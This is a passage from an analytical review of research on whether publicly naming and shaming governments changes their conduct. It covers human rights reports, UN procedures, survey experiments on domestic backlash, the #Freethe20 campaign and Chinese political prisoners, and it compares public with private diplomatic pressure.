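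Another explanation is that publicity helps to uncover torture, which happens in secret, whereas anyone can see whether a country has held an election. Instrumental variables do not remove this bias, because extra scrutiny would raise recorded torture even if campaigners chose their targets at random. The results are therefore better evidence that naming does not quickly end torture than that it makes torture worse.

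### Who else applies pressure

Some narrower studies are more encouraging. Franklin, in *Shame on You* (2008), analysed 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995. He found that after outsiders criticised a government, it repressed later challenges less.

Matthew Krain's *J'accuse!* (2012) examined genocides and political mass killings under way between 1976 and 2008, and found that criticism from campaigners, the Western press and the UN was associated with less severe killing. The study avoids the crudest form of the selection problem because all the states in it were already committing mass murder. Mass killing is also harder to hide than torture. But a government may kill fewer people because it has already killed or driven out most of those it was targeting.

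Amanda Murdie and David Davis studied whether local organisations make a difference, using data on the activities of more than 400 human rights organisations from 1992 onwards, including how often they criticised each government. *Shaming and Blaming* (2012) found that conduct improved when human rights organisations were also present inside the country, or when other governments and groups joined in the criticism. Criticism by human rights organisations was not enough by itself. openDemocracy's summary of the work, *Shaming and blaming*, attributes success to "the right combination of partners and conditions". However, a government that allows these organisations to operate may already be readier to improve, so their presence could be partly a sign of progress rather than its cause.

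Praise may also help when combined with criticism. *For better or worse* (2021) compared UN reports that only criticised a state, reports that only praised it and reports that did both. Only the mixed reports were followed by better protection of human rights. The article's explanation is that a mixed report helps officials understand how to put a treaty into practice. Another possibility is that experts find more to praise in a government that is already improving.

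The nearest thing to a meta-analysis is the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming*, a review of 23 reports. Only two dealt directly with mass atrocities, while the other 21 covered related outcomes such as civilian killings. The museum found mixed results and limited evidence about what makes naming succeed. Averaging the estimates would not help much, because the studies measure different kinds of criticism and conduct. Newer data may allow closer comparisons. Zhou, Kiyani and Crabtree (2025), in *Quantifying women's rights naming and shaming*, used the text of 10,760 human rights reports to measure how intense the criticism was, whereas many earlier studies only counted it.

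### Complaints by individuals

People who say their government has abused them can complain to the UN Human Rights Committee if that government has accepted the procedure. The committee's rulings publicly name the state but do not legally bind it. Schoner (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, collected 984 complaints against 44 repressive states and studied the conduct of 56 such states up to 2016.

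The committee takes about four years on average to rule on a complaint, and governments cannot reliably predict when a ruling will come. A ruling is therefore less likely than a press release to coincide with a new wave of abuse.

States' conduct improved in years when the committee ruled that they had violated rights such as freedom from torture. It did not improve when victims filed complaints or when the committee rejected them, which suggests that the committee's authority mattered. Each adverse ruling was associated with a gain of only a few hundredths of a unit. Simmons and Creamer found a much larger gain, on a similar score, for a round of review under the Convention against Torture.

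The gain appeared only when a lawyer or an organisation had represented the victim, as in 62 per cent of the rulings. Schoner argues that these representatives publicise the ruling and keep up the pressure, which fits Murdie and Davis's finding about local organisations. But representatives may also choose stronger cases or more responsive governments. The main result was no longer statistically significant when Schoner controlled for both other kinds of public criticism and lasting differences between countries, although the data on other criticism cover fewer years, which makes any effect harder to detect.

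Algeria has long held out against the committee's decisions. A 2021 Al Jazeera article quoted by Schoner reported that the committee had decided 44 Algerian cases and that Algeria had implemented none of the decisions. A campaigner for the families of people who disappeared in the 1990s told Schoner that the decisions still annoy the government, which cares about its image.

### A lottery for public reviews

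The best answer to the selection problem comes from the Universal Periodic Review, a public review of every United Nations member's human rights record held every few years. Other governments question the state's delegation for three and a half hours and make recommendations. In September 2007 the UN Human Rights Council drew lots to decide the order, so for most states the year of the review was random.

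In *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, Schmidt (2025) used this lottery to compare states that were under review with states that were not, from 2008 to 2020. The reviews seem to have changed how governments dealt with past abuses.

| What a state did in a given year | Chance without a review | Chance in a review year |
|---|---|---|
| Granted an amnesty to political opponents | 2.4% | 4.4% |
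| Began prosecuting its own officials for human rights abuses | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| Set up a truth commission | 1.6% | 0.2% |

States under review were also less likely to grant their own officials an amnesty for human rights abuses. Israel's review in October 2013 is an unusually direct example of how governments use these measures. Its delegation announced at the start that Israel would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that night, and several of its critics welcomed the news and asked for more releases.

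States set up one truth commission in a review year, when the usual rate would have produced about seven. Schmidt thinks governments choose measures that make them look good and avoid those that could expose further abuses. The fall in truth commissions matters for candour because they are one way for a state to investigate and disclose its own wrongdoing, though the numbers are small.

The lottery also had exceptions, since the review dates of 56 states depended on when their terms on the council ended. Schmidt compared the results with thousands of simulated lotteries that kept these 56 dates fixed. The finding on amnesties held up, but the findings on prosecutions and truth commissions became less certain.

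The reviews had no detectable effect on torture, political killings or respect for human rights in general. That counts against the idea that public criticism makes governments more abusive, at least when the criticism comes in a scheduled review that every state must undergo. But the comparison is between review years and other years, so it would not detect any benefit of having a permanent system of reviews. A year is also a short time to change how thousands of police officers behave.

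### New laws and lost loans

Naming also seems to affect legislation. Since 2001 the US State Department has published a report grading other governments on their efforts against human trafficking. Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in *Politics by Number* (2015) that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and that poor grades added to the pressure.

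They attribute this to embarrassment among officials, pressure from abroad and campaigns at home. But American law also allows the president to withhold some kinds of aid from governments with the lowest grade. As with Japan and the ivory ban, it is hard to separate a threat to a state's reputation from a threat to its interests. An unenforced law against trafficking may also do little for victims.

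Public naming can cost a state money even when nobody has announced a penalty. *The Cost of Shame* (2009), by James Lebovic and Erik Voeten, found that after the UN Commission on Human Rights condemned a government, lending by international institutions fell considerably, especially from the World Bank, while total aid from individual governments did not. Lebovic and Voeten argue that a condemnation showed lenders both that a state abused its citizens and that it had too little support to block the resolution. It also gave the institutions political cover to cut lending when they might otherwise have found it awkward.

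Downs would count this loss of a loan as enforcement. It may not improve the government's conduct, since the government could do without the loan or borrow elsewhere. It would also make a leaked confession more damaging.

### Criticism from friends and rivals

The studies so far mostly treat criticism as the same whoever makes it. Terman, in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), argues that its effect depends on the relationship between critic and target. A government risks little by criticising a rival, and may hope to damage the rival's reputation or please its own voters. Bassan-Nygate (2025), in *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?*, found in two experiments that Americans thought better of their government when it condemned abuses abroad. Leaders of the target state can dismiss a rival's criticism as hostile, and may gain support at home by defying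 it.

A government risks more by criticising an ally than by criticising another state, because it could lose trade, military cooperation or diplomatic support. The ally therefore has reason to think the government is serious, and it also wants to protect the relationship. If Terman is right, governments are most willing to criticise the states that are least likely to change in response.

Aloisi's review of Terman's book *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2024) describes several of its cases. After American criticism over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, Saudi Arabia released some dissidents from prison, and Terman believes sustained pressure would have achieved more. In Uganda, by contrast, President Yoweri Museveni publicly signed a harsh law against homosexuality in 2014 and presented it as resistance to foreign interference. The Ugandan case fits the theory imperfectly, because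 Uganda was an American security partner and received substantial American aid.

The statistical evidence comes from the Universal Periodic Review, in which a state must say publicly which recommendations it accepts. An analysis published in 2018 covered 41,066 recommendations and graded them by how demanding they were. States accepted 96 per cent of the least demanding recommendations, 84 per cent of those in the middle and 56 per cent of the most demanding.

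The analysis measured friendship partly by how similarly two states voted in the UN General Assembly. Friends made milder recommendations, though military allies still made 1,454 of the most demanding kind. When two recommendations were equally demanding and on the same subject, the state under review was about six percentage points more likely to accept the one from a government whose voting was one standard deviation closer to its own. The gap was eight points for the most demanding recommendations. States were also more willing to accept criticism from countries that sold them arms, but the results for aid donors were inconsistent.

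Accepting a recommendation is only a promise. UPR Info found that within about two and a half years governments had at least partly carried out 48 per cent of the recommendations they accepted, compared with 19 per cent of the rest. Some of this difference must arise because governments accept what they already intend to do. Friendly governments may also ask for easier things in ways that a three-point scale does not capture. In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), Terman and Byun found that governments' willingness to criticise their partners varies with the subject, which they attribute to how sensitive the subject is for the target. The six-point gap therefore probably overstates the effect of criticism from a friendly government.

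Keen (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, accepts most of Terman's argument but worries about how governments might use it. Terman recommends engaging with hostile governments instead of isolating them, and Keen replies that engagement can easily become complicity. He cites Sri Lanka in 2008–2009, where Western governments missed major opportunities to press the government over attacks on Tamil civilians, including attacks in zones it had declared safe.

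He also found that reluctance to criticise Sudan in the late 1980s did great damage during a famine, and that public exposure eventually helped to end it. Sudan was then a tentative Western ally, so its response fits Terman's theory. It later turned towards the Middle East, and Western governments lost much of their influence in Sudan. An ally's criticism may therefore work partly by using up the goodwill between the two states.

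### From human rights to security treaties

Public naming most clearly affects decisions that a government can make quickly and outsiders can see, such as passing a law, starting a prosecution or freeing a prisoner. It can also reduce international lending. Its effect on killings and torture is smaller and much less certain.

The evidence on which states respond to public naming is patchy. Local organisations, legal representatives and close ties with the critic seem to help. Democratic institutions do not always make a response more likely. Hafner-Burton found that democracies did not respond better than other states, and Schmidt found the clearest effects on amnesties for opponents where courts placed few limits on the government, perhaps because such a government can free prisoners without anyone else's approval.

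These conditions are less common under security treaties. Like the hidden nuclear programmes that Dai discusses, a secret missile factory may have no victims to complain, and the people who know of it may face prison if they speak. A state's military rivals also have the strongest reason to watch and accuse it, and in Terman's theory their accusations have the least influence. Large military powers seldom depend on the World Bank either.

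On the other hand, the parties to an arms treaty can respond to a breach in kind. If Merrin finds that Varland has built forbidden missiles, it can build some of its own, whereas no government would punish a neighbour for torture by torturing its own citizens. Naming could be more powerful under an arms treaty because it can prompt rivals to rearm, but it might also start an arms race, as Carnegie and Carson warn.

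NATO provides a rare statistical test in the field of security, although it concerns allies' spending promises rather than breaches of an arms treaty. American presidents have long complained in public that other members spend too little on defence. In *Transatlantic Shakedown*, Becker, Kreps and colleagues (2024) compared presidents' statements with each ally's spending and concluded that the criticism was at best ineffective. Economic conditions such as growth and unemployment predicted contributions better. Terman co-wrote the article, but its result fits poorly with her theory, since the critic was a powerful friend on whom the others depended.

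In 2025 NATO's members promised to spend 5 per cent of national income on defence and security by 2035. Kiratli, in *What Americans really think when European allies don't cooperate*, attributes this largely to their wish to satisfy American demands. But by then President Trump had gone beyond criticism and threatened to encourage Russian aggression against members that spent too little. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also given European governments a strong reason of their own to rearm.

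## Experiments on how citizens react to criticism of their country

A government that ignores foreign criticism may still worry about its own voters. If Merrin names Varland, Varland's newspapers may report it, and readers may demand that the ministry repair the filters. But there may also be a backlash, in which readers resent Merrin's interference and rally behind their ministers, who could then gain support by leaving the filters broken.

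Cross-national statistics can't easily separate the effect of foreign criticism from the effect of the conduct being criticised, because governments choose whom to criticise. In a survey experiment, researchers give everyone the same account of what a government did, add a passage of foreign criticism for a randomly chosen group, and ask everyone for their opinion. Since only chance determines who reads the criticism, any sizeable difference between the groups' answers is probably due to it.

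### Americans and the Paris Agreement

Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022), ran four such experiments on American adults. The first had 2,884 participants and took place in autumn 2018, after President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Participants read about an imagined future in which the country rejoined and promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25 per cent. Half also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

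| What the US government then did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 per cent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 per cent, as promised | 73% | 70% |

The government lost 22 points from criticism when it had kept part of its promise, and very little otherwise. Tingley and Tomz had expected this, because people who already think doing nothing is disgraceful learn little from foreigners who agree with them, and people whose government has kept its word can dismiss the criticism as unfair. People are unsure how to judge a half-kept promise, so they are easier to persuade. Varland, which exceeded its limit by 12 per cent, would probably count as having partly kept its promise.

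If other countries criticise only broken promises, a government gains about 30 points by moving from the small cut to the full one, compared with 9 if nobody criticises it. But criticism also reduces the gain from making the small cut instead of doing nothing, from 47 points to 26, so a government that can't manage full compliance has less reason to make any cut.

Every participant knew what the government had done, so the experiment measured the effect of shaming, not of revealing a hidden breach. The column without criticism gives a rough idea of how knowing about a breach might affect opinion by itself. Approval there was 9 points lower for the small cut than for the full one, and some of that gap must reflect the size of the cut rather than the breach. A treaty body that only reports a breach may therefore move opinion much less than governments that condemn it.

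The promise also affects public opinion before any foreigner criticizes the country. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley and Tomz, 2019) found that Americans were much more supportive of emission controls when they read that their country had joined the Paris Agreement, even though each country sets its own, non-binding target. Criticism also seems to have little effect unless the government has broken a promise. When the government made the full cut, critics could complain only that it was doing too little, and approval barely changed.

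### Apology and defiance

Tingley and Tomz ran two further experiments on how a criticised government should reply. In the first, with 1,160 participants, the government said its critics were right, apologised and promised to do more. The loss of approval for the small cut shrank from 22 points to 8. In the second, with another 1,214 participants, the government told other countries not to meddle, and the loss was still 16 points. Defiance helped among Republicans and independents but backfired among Democrats.

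This result is encouraging for public self-reports. In the earlier example, the harm from exposure was 50, and a public confession was worthwhile only if the chance of detection was at least 0.34. If an apology reduced the harm in the same proportion as in the experiment, to about 18, whether the state confessed or was caught, the threshold would fall to about 0.16. This is only an illustration, because exposure can hurt a state in ways that an apology at home does not repair. Tingley and Tomz also doubt that the public would keep accepting apologies if the government never did anything more.

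*Race, shaming, and international human rights* (Búzás and Bassan-Nygate, 2024) examined a more aggressive reply, in which a shamed government accuses its critics of racism. The respondents were Americans judging foreign governments. The accusation won back some, but not all, of the support the government had lost.

### Chinese citizens and an American critic

Criticism had the opposite effect in China. *Citizens and Condemnation* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2018) reports a February 2016 survey of 1,200 Chinese internet users about women's rights. One group read that an American spokeswoman had criticised conditions in China and called on the government to improve them. Another read the same words attributed to an African Union spokeswoman, and a third read nothing.

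American criticism made people about 6.6 percentage points less likely to agree that women's rights in China were not good enough, and about 7.7 points less willing to sign a petition for improvements. The African Union's criticism had no effect. The backlash was stronger among people with more national pride. Dislike of Americans does not seem to explain it, since people who thought well of the United States reacted at least as strongly. Distrust of US policy towards China mattered more.

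At the end of the survey, the participants who had read criticism saw one more sentence, in which the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government, not the Chinese people. The backlash then disappeared. Gruffydd-Jones takes this as evidence that people had been defending their nation rather than their rulers. But the same people answered the question twice, so their initial irritation may also have worn off.

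In their fourth experiment, with 2,878 Americans in January 2021, Tingley and Tomz also varied who made the criticism. Approval of the small cut fell by 13 to 19 points whether the criticism came from allies, from other countries or from both, with no systematic difference between the three. This fits poorly with Terman's theory that criticism from friends works better. However, countries that are not allies may still be friendly, so the experiment does not show how Americans would react to criticism from China or Russia.

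### Americans criticised over human rights

In survey experiments described in her 2023 book, Terman found a backlash among Americans too. According to Keen, her respondents largely supported international criticism over human rights until it was aimed at the United States. Criticism of the United States made them "less willing to mobilize for human rights norms". Terman told Lee (2023), in *Q&A*, that shaming increases nationalist feeling and hostility towards human rights campaigns, and that leaders who give in to it lose legitimacy at home.

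Americans reacted differently in the two sets of experiments. One likely reason is that an accusation of human rights abuse is a harsher judgement on a country than a complaint about its energy laws. The researchers also measured different reactions. Tingley and Tomz asked whether people approved of what the government had done, while Terman's finding concerns their willingness to campaign. Someone could think a climate law is too weak and still resent foreigners for saying so.

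Israelis have also reacted defensively. Abramson, Menon and Gitlin (2025) found in *Whose Critique Matters?* that criticism from non-Israelis made Israelis less supportive of efforts to improve Palestinians' human rights.

### Who hears the criticism

Most of these experiments required participants to read the criticism, but outside a survey many people would skip the article. In *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) therefore asked 1,163 Chinese internet users in June 2021 which of three headlines they would like to read about: American condemnation of China's response to COVID-19, the vaccination of foreign students in Guangzhou, or monster movies. He then randomly gave each person either the article on American criticism or the one on monster movies.

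The 397 participants who had chosen to read the criticism, about a third of the total, were less nationalist than the others, and reading it hardly changed their views. Among those who had preferred another story, criticism raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 points and with local government by 4.8. It barely affected their opinion of how the authorities had handled COVID-19, perhaps because they had lived through the epidemic and already made up their minds. They also became 5 to 6 points more likely to support independent inquiries into the early response. Gruffydd-Jones suggests that some may have expected an inquiry to clear their government, so the increase may not be entirely a gain for accountability.

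These effects are small, though the true backlash may be somewhat larger because everyone in the study had seen the critical headline. Even so, the results suggest that criticism does little harm if only interested readers see it, so a government that wants a backlash has to spread the criticism itself.

The Chinese government seems to do this. In his earlier study, Gruffydd-Jones found that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had reported 228 of 1,337 instances of foreign pressure over human rights between 1979 and 2011. American criticism was much more likely to appear than criticism from other Western countries, and criticism from elsewhere hardly appeared at all. After violence in the city of Urumqi in 2009, Turkish ministers called the Chinese crackdown genocide, but state media did not report the accusation. In the four weeks after a clash between Washington and Beijing,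 the newspaper carried about five times as much American criticism as at other times.

The newspaper almost never printed criticism that detailed particular violations. This is a problem for public naming by treaty bodies, whose findings consist largely of such details. A Chinese reader would be more likely to see a vague American denunciation than a neutral committee's precise report, although the denunciation is more likely to provoke a backlash.

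### Snyder's explanation of backlash

Psychologists distinguish guilt, which concerns a bad act, from shame, which concerns a flaw in the person. Someone who feels guilty can put the matter right, while someone who feels ashamed may see no remedy and become angry or hide the fault. Snyder (2019) applies this distinction to nations in *Backlash against human rights shaming*. People draw some of their self-esteem from their country's standing, so they may take an attack on its character personally. Local leaders can then use their anger to build a movement against the critics, and that movement may last long after the original dispute.

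One of his examples comes from Kenya, where British churches tried to end female genital cutting in the 1920s and 1930s. In Kabare, the clergy relied on discussion, and the rate of cutting had fallen to 35 per cent by the end of the century. In Kigare, where the clergy used shaming and excommunication, the rate was still around 60 per cent. The contrast suggests that discussion worked better, but the methods were not assigned at random, and the two districts may have differed in many other ways.

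The experiments support part of Snyder's argument. In China, the backlash was strongest among people with the most national pride, and it disappeared when the critic blamed only the government. Snyder likewise advises critics to condemn individuals and their acts rather than the wider group. But he also expects outsiders to provoke resistance, and the African Union is as much an outsider in China as the United States is. A critic's perceived hostility seems to matter more than whether it is foreign.

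The Paris experiments are harder to reconcile with Snyder's view. Foreigners told Americans that their country should be ashamed, and Americans turned against their government's policy in response. Even among Republicans, approval of the small cut fell by 15 points. Snyder could reply that his view concerns shaming that attacks a group's identity, and that few Americans build their identity around carbon emissions. That is reasonable, but the theory then needs a way to identify in advance which subjects touch a nation's identity. Otherwise its supporters could explain any result by deciding afterwards whether the subject was sensitive.

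Snyder recommends presenting a standard as technical advice for succeeding at a task, and he cites Chayes and Chayes on breaches caused by incapacity. For Varland, this would mean an engineer's report on the filters instead of a speech about its selfishness. Snyder is less certain about secrecy. Some of the writers he discusses think that tactful silence lets an offender return to good behavior without losing face, while others think that hidden shame gets worse until someone confronts it openly. Snyder treats this as a trade-off that depends on the setting.

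### From opinions to policy

These experiments measure what people say after reading a few sentences, and nobody followed the participants for months to see whether their views lasted. Gruffydd-Jones concedes that his Chinese respondents may have felt only brief annoyance. But when he interviewed 100 people in public places, many defended China's record with examples instead of just rejecting the criticism, which suggests that they had thought about it. Tingley and Tomz point out that their results show how citizens would react if they learned of foreign criticism, and that many would never hear of it.

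Opinion also has to affect policy. An American who dislikes a weak climate law may still vote for the president who signed it, because other issues matter more to them. Leaders in closed systems may not need public approval, although they sometimes respond to public opinion. China executed Nie Shubin for a killing to which another man confessed ten years later, and public anger over the case helped bring about criminal justice reforms. Protests in late 2022 also helped end China's COVID-19 lockdowns.

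None of the experiments above tested how citizens react when their country breaks an arms treaty. One survey experiment asked people whether their government should join a hypothetical ban on explosive weapons. Praise from other countries increased support for joining, while shaming did not. But joining a treaty is a different decision from returning to compliance with one.

An accusation of breaking an arms treaty would usually come from a military rival, as the criticism did in the Chinese experiments. Citizens might believe that the forbidden weapon protects them, and they would know much less about it than about an epidemic or a wrongful execution. A government that controls the press could keep the accusation from them, or publicise it as proof of the rival's hostility.

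## Public and private pressure compared on the same kind of case

A government that can turn foreign criticism to its advantage at home may be easier to influence in private. To test this, a researcher would compare similar cases that diplomats raised publicly with ones they raised only privately. Such comparisons are rare because private diplomacy leaves little public trace. When an ambassador quietly asks a foreign minister to free a prisoner, neither has much reason to announce it, whatever the answer. If nobody has publicised a case, an outsider can't tell whether diplomats are working on it or have forgotten it.

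Political imprisonment is better suited than most treaty breaches to comparing public and private pressure, because each case has a named prisoner, an arrest date and sometimes a release date.

### The campaign to free twenty women

In September 2015 the US government launched #Freethe20, a campaign for twenty women imprisoned for political reasons by thirteen countries. It named nineteen of them, and the twentieth was an unnamed prisoner in North Korea. Myrick and Weinstein, in *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy* (2022), compared the nineteen with two other groups.

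The first comparison group consisted of women whom the State Department had considered for the campaign but left out. Excluding those who were already free when the campaign began leaves fourteen for a fair comparison. The second group came from Amnesty International's urgent appeals and included women whom the same countries had held for more than two months at some point between 2000 and 2015.

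| Group | Women | Share released |
|---|---|---|
| Featured in the campaign | 19 | 89% |
| Considered but left out, and still in prison at the launch | 14 | 29% |
| Subjects of Amnesty appeals in the same countries | 233 | 44% |

The figures for the first two groups describe the women's situation three years after the launch. If officials had picked the nineteen featured women at random from the 33 in those groups, a gap this large in their favour would occur by chance about once in 2,000 draws.

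The true gap is probably smaller. Myrick and Weinstein list Irom Sharmila, an Indian activist, as still a prisoner in September 2018, but she had ended her hunger strike in 2016, left custody and stood for election the following year. Two more of the fourteen were released around the end of the three years, Victoire Ingabire in Rwanda that September and Aasia Bibi in Pakistan two months later. Counting all three as freed raises the release rate for the women left out to 50 per cent, and a gap as large as the one that remains would arise by chance about once in 60 draws.

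Some of the featured women's releases also had other explanations. Bui Thi Minh Hang, a Vietnamese blogger, left prison in February 2017 because her three-year sentence had ended. Russia freed the Ukrainian pilot Nadiya Savchenko in exchange for two Russian servicemen held by Ukraine.

Officials did not choose the cases at random. They told Myrick and Weinstein that they had wanted a spread of regions and had not gone after "low-hanging fruit". The countries on the final list were no weaker on average than those on the longer list, and only slightly more autocratic. But embassies had other interests to protect. Officials probably left out two women in Bahrain because the US military relies on the country, though they included an Egyptian student, Sanaa Seif, over objections from colleagues.

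The Amnesty group partly solves this problem because it keeps the list of countries the same, but it introduces another because its members were in greater danger than the featured women. Amnesty had raised concerns about the death penalty in 39 per cent of the group's cases and none of the featured women's, and about torture in 75 per cent of the group's cases and 26 per cent of the featured women's. Myrick and Weinstein therefore repeated the comparison without the torture cases, leaving 72 women, and separately without the death penalty cases, leaving 157. The featured women were still more likely to go free, but in some versions their advantage fell from about 46 percentage points to between 25 and 28.

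They also calculated how large a hidden difference between the groups would have to be to account for the result. A factor three times as strong as the threat of the death penalty would still leave an advantage of 34 points. That makes most other explanations less of a concern, but a government's private intention to release a woman could easily have a stronger effect. A diplomat following her case might hear of such an intention, but it would not appear in Amnesty's appeals. Vietnam, for example, released the blogger Ta Phong Tan in the month of the launch, a few weeks after Secretary of State John Kerry had visited. The results still hold when both Vietnamese cases are removed.

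### How the publicity may have worked

Every woman in the campaign received publicity, and American officials also worked privately for at least some of them. The release rates therefore measure the effect of the two methods together. To separate the two effects, Myrick and Weinstein relied on interviews and on counts of news articles and internet searches.

The researchers found little sign that publicity had embarrassed the governments concerned or moved other people abroad to act, which is the usual explanation. Searches for the women's names rose in September 2015, as did the number of articles about them, but both fell back within a month or two.

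Their explanation begins with disagreements inside the US government. Before the campaign, officials who wanted to press for a prisoner's release often met resistance from colleagues who were protecting a military base or a trade negotiation, and the disagreement could mean that nothing was done. Once the US government had publicly asked for a particular woman's freedom, those colleagues found it harder to object. Officials who wanted her released could then raise the case privately and offer the foreign government something specific in return. On this account, publicity worked mainly by changing the US government's own priorities.

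The evidence for this is ten long interviews with American officials and campaigners who worked on #Freethe20, plus shorter exchanges with fifteen other officials. They are well placed to describe what changed inside the State Department, but they know much less about why ministers in Baku or Hanoi decided to release someone. They may also prefer an explanation in which their own efforts mattered.

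Weinstein was deputy to the US ambassador to the United Nations from 2013 to 2015, according to *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy* (2019), the Freeman Spogli Institute's announcement of a talk he gave on the research. That probably helped him reach the right people, but it also meant he was judging the work of some former colleagues. The announcement describes the finding a little differently, as evidence that governments respond best when private coercion accompanies public pressure. The argument about deadlock in Washington became prominent only in the published article.

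The news counts are weak evidence that governments are not embarrassed, because a government may dislike hearing its prisoner's name at the United Nations even if newspapers lose interest within weeks.

Twenty cases are also too few to show which part of the campaign mattered. Only two of the nineteen women were still prisoners after three years, one in Eritrea and one in Venezuela, so there are hardly any failures to compare with the successes. The nineteen cases were not fully independent either, since three of the women belonged to opposition parties in Ethiopia and a single decision in Addis Ababa may have freed all three. Syria and Iran fit the theory poorly, because the United States had almost no working relations with either, yet each released the woman the campaign had named. Private offers from Washington are unlikely to explain Syria's release, at least.

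The campaign probably helped some of the women. The argument about bureaucratic deadlock is plausible and would explain why a short burst of attention could have effects long afterwards. But a proper test would need a record of which governments received private offers, and officials have good reason to keep that secret.

### Prisoners in China

China released Wei Jingsheng, one of its best-known dissidents, in September 1993, six months early and nine days before the vote on whether Beijing would host the 2000 Olympics. Liu Xiaobo, another well-known dissident, won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in custody in 2017. In *International Attention and the Treatment of Political Prisoners*, Gruffydd-Jones (2021) looked for a general pattern behind such cases, using a US congressional commission's database of nearly 8,800 prisoners.

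He counted a prisoner as publicised if the *New York Times*, an Amnesty urgent appeal or the State Department's annual human rights report had mentioned the case before the release. He studied 789 people whom China had sentenced and later released between 1994 and 2017, and a separate group of 1,874 people detained for more than fifteen days. The detention cases all date from 2008 onwards because earlier records seldom explain why the police let someone go.

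Publicity raised a detainee's chance of release before sentencing by 7.4 percentage points, or about 70 per cent. It had no detectable effect on the chance of early release after sentencing. When Gruffydd-Jones matched publicised detainees with others of the same type, sex, occupation and region, the effect before sentencing was larger, at roughly 11 to 17 points, and the effect after sentencing was still indistinguishable from zero.

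He attributes this to the authorities valuing some prisoners more than others. Local police make many of the arrests and often pick up people who matter little to leaders in Beijing. Foreign attention can mean that holding such a detainee is no longer worth the trouble. By the time someone is sentenced, the government has usually decided to keep them and has already put up with some foreign complaints.

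The cases of two Tibetan writers, both publicised by Amnesty, show the difference. Tagyal criticised the official response to an earthquake in 2010, and the police released him on bail after three months. Shokjang protested in 2015 against the central government's policy of keeping security forces in Tibet, and served a full three-year sentence.

Detainees who received publicity but still went to trial got sentences more than a year and a half longer than those of similar prisoners. This may be retaliation. But publicity may also free the detainees who matter least to the government, so that those who still face trial are the ones it most wants to punish. Their sentences would then be longer even if Amnesty's publicity had no influence on judges. The data are not enough to determine how much each explanation contributes.

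Campaigners might also pick people who are about to be freed anyway. To check, Gruffydd-Jones looked at China Human Rights Defenders, a small organisation in Washington that profiles similar prisoners with similar aims. The *New York Times* mentioned it 13 times between 2008 and 2017, compared with 1,410 mentions of Amnesty. Its profiles did not improve a detainee's chances of release, which suggests that Amnesty's profiles helped because of its reach, not its choice of cases. The two organisations choose somewhat different cases, though, so the check is helpful but not decisive.

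The source of the publicity mattered more over time. In the 1990s, sentenced prisoners whom only the State Department had named were more likely than others to get out early. By the 2010s, they were less likely to. Attention from Amnesty and the *New York Times* made little difference throughout. Gruffydd-Jones thinks China became more willing to defy the United States as it grew richer. The change fits Terman's view that a rival's criticism has little influence, but it also suggests that such criticism can work while the target still depends on the rival.

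A common argument for private diplomacy is that it lets leaders give way without looking weak to their own citizens. If that is right, publicity should backfire most when the Chinese press has covered the case. Gruffydd-Jones found no such pattern, but the *People's Daily* had reported the arrests of only about 1 per cent of the detainees and the sentences of about 5 per cent of the convicted prisoners, so he had few covered cases to examine.

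The study does not measure how prisoners were treated in custody, so Gruffydd-Jones did not test his suggestion that publicity may greatly reduce mistreatment, though many former prisoners would agree with it. He also could not observe private diplomacy. American officials had almost certainly also raised privately the cases of prisoners named in the State Department's reports, and someone may have lobbied privately for some of the prisoners he counts as unpublicised. The number of releases before sentencing rose by about half in the four weeks before and after high-level meetings between the two governments, where American leaders could press China both publicly and privately.

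### The United Nations' confidential complaints

The UN Commission on Human Rights ran a private procedure and a public one side by side for more than thirty years, so it should offer a comparison that diplomacy does not. From 1967 it could openly debate abuses in a particular country. Resolution 1503, adopted in May 1970, added a confidential route for complaints from individuals and NGOs. According to the commission's *Background Note* (2005), the complaints had to show "consistent patterns of gross and reliably attested human rights violations", and the commission had by then examined 86 countries under this confidential procedure.

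The commission discussed these cases in closed session and did not tell the complainants what it had decided. From 1978 its chair announced which countries it had considered, so a government could no longer hide that it had been accused, though it could still keep the details private.

Chile and Argentina seem natural to compare because both had military governments in the 1970s that abducted and killed their opponents. The commission set up a public inquiry into Chile in 1975 but handled the complaints about Argentina confidentially from 1980 to 1984. Argentina's military rulers gave up power in 1983, several years before Chile's did.

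Argentina's government collapsed after losing the Falklands War, so the confidential procedure does not deserve the credit. The government's abuses were also publicly known. *Argentina and the heavy weight of the past* describes how Amnesty sent a mission there in 1976 and published a strong report the next year, and two other organisations had sent missions by April 1979. Argentina also sold grain to the Soviet Union, whose diplomats helped to shield it, whereas the Soviet bloc was among Chile's fiercest critics.

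In *The Politics of Shame* (2006), James Lebovic and Erik Voeten studied how the commission chose its targets from 1977 to 2001. They found that during the Cold War those choices depended a good deal on power and political alliances. Afterwards they depended more on how badly a government treated people, and on its record of joining treaties and cooperating in work such as peacekeeping. For much of the period, states that escaped public condemnation therefore differed from those condemned in their allies as well as their conduct, and a comparison of the two groups' later behavior would have to account for both.

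No published study seems to have made that comparison. Lebovic and Voeten's later article, *The Cost of Shame*, examined whether condemned states lost aid and loans, not whether they treated their citizens better. Material for a study exists. In December 2000 the UN human rights office compiled the once-confidential papers on Argentina, and the first volume, OHCHR's *1503 procedure* (2000), runs to 283 pages. But many countries would be hard to classify as cases of public or private pressure, because the commission often began in private and went public later. It examined Myanmar confidentially before appointing a public investigator in 1992, and did the same with Sudan a year later.

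### Substitutes or stages

The two methods have usually been parts of one process. The commission turned to publicity when private examination had not worked, as the European torture committee does. #Freethe20 began with a public appeal, which made private bargaining possible. Both orders make sense, since publicity can make a case urgent but governments rarely agree on terms in public.

The success of private pressure is very hard to judge because a private request that works may never become known, while one that fails often turns into a public case. A simple count of results would therefore be unfair to both methods.

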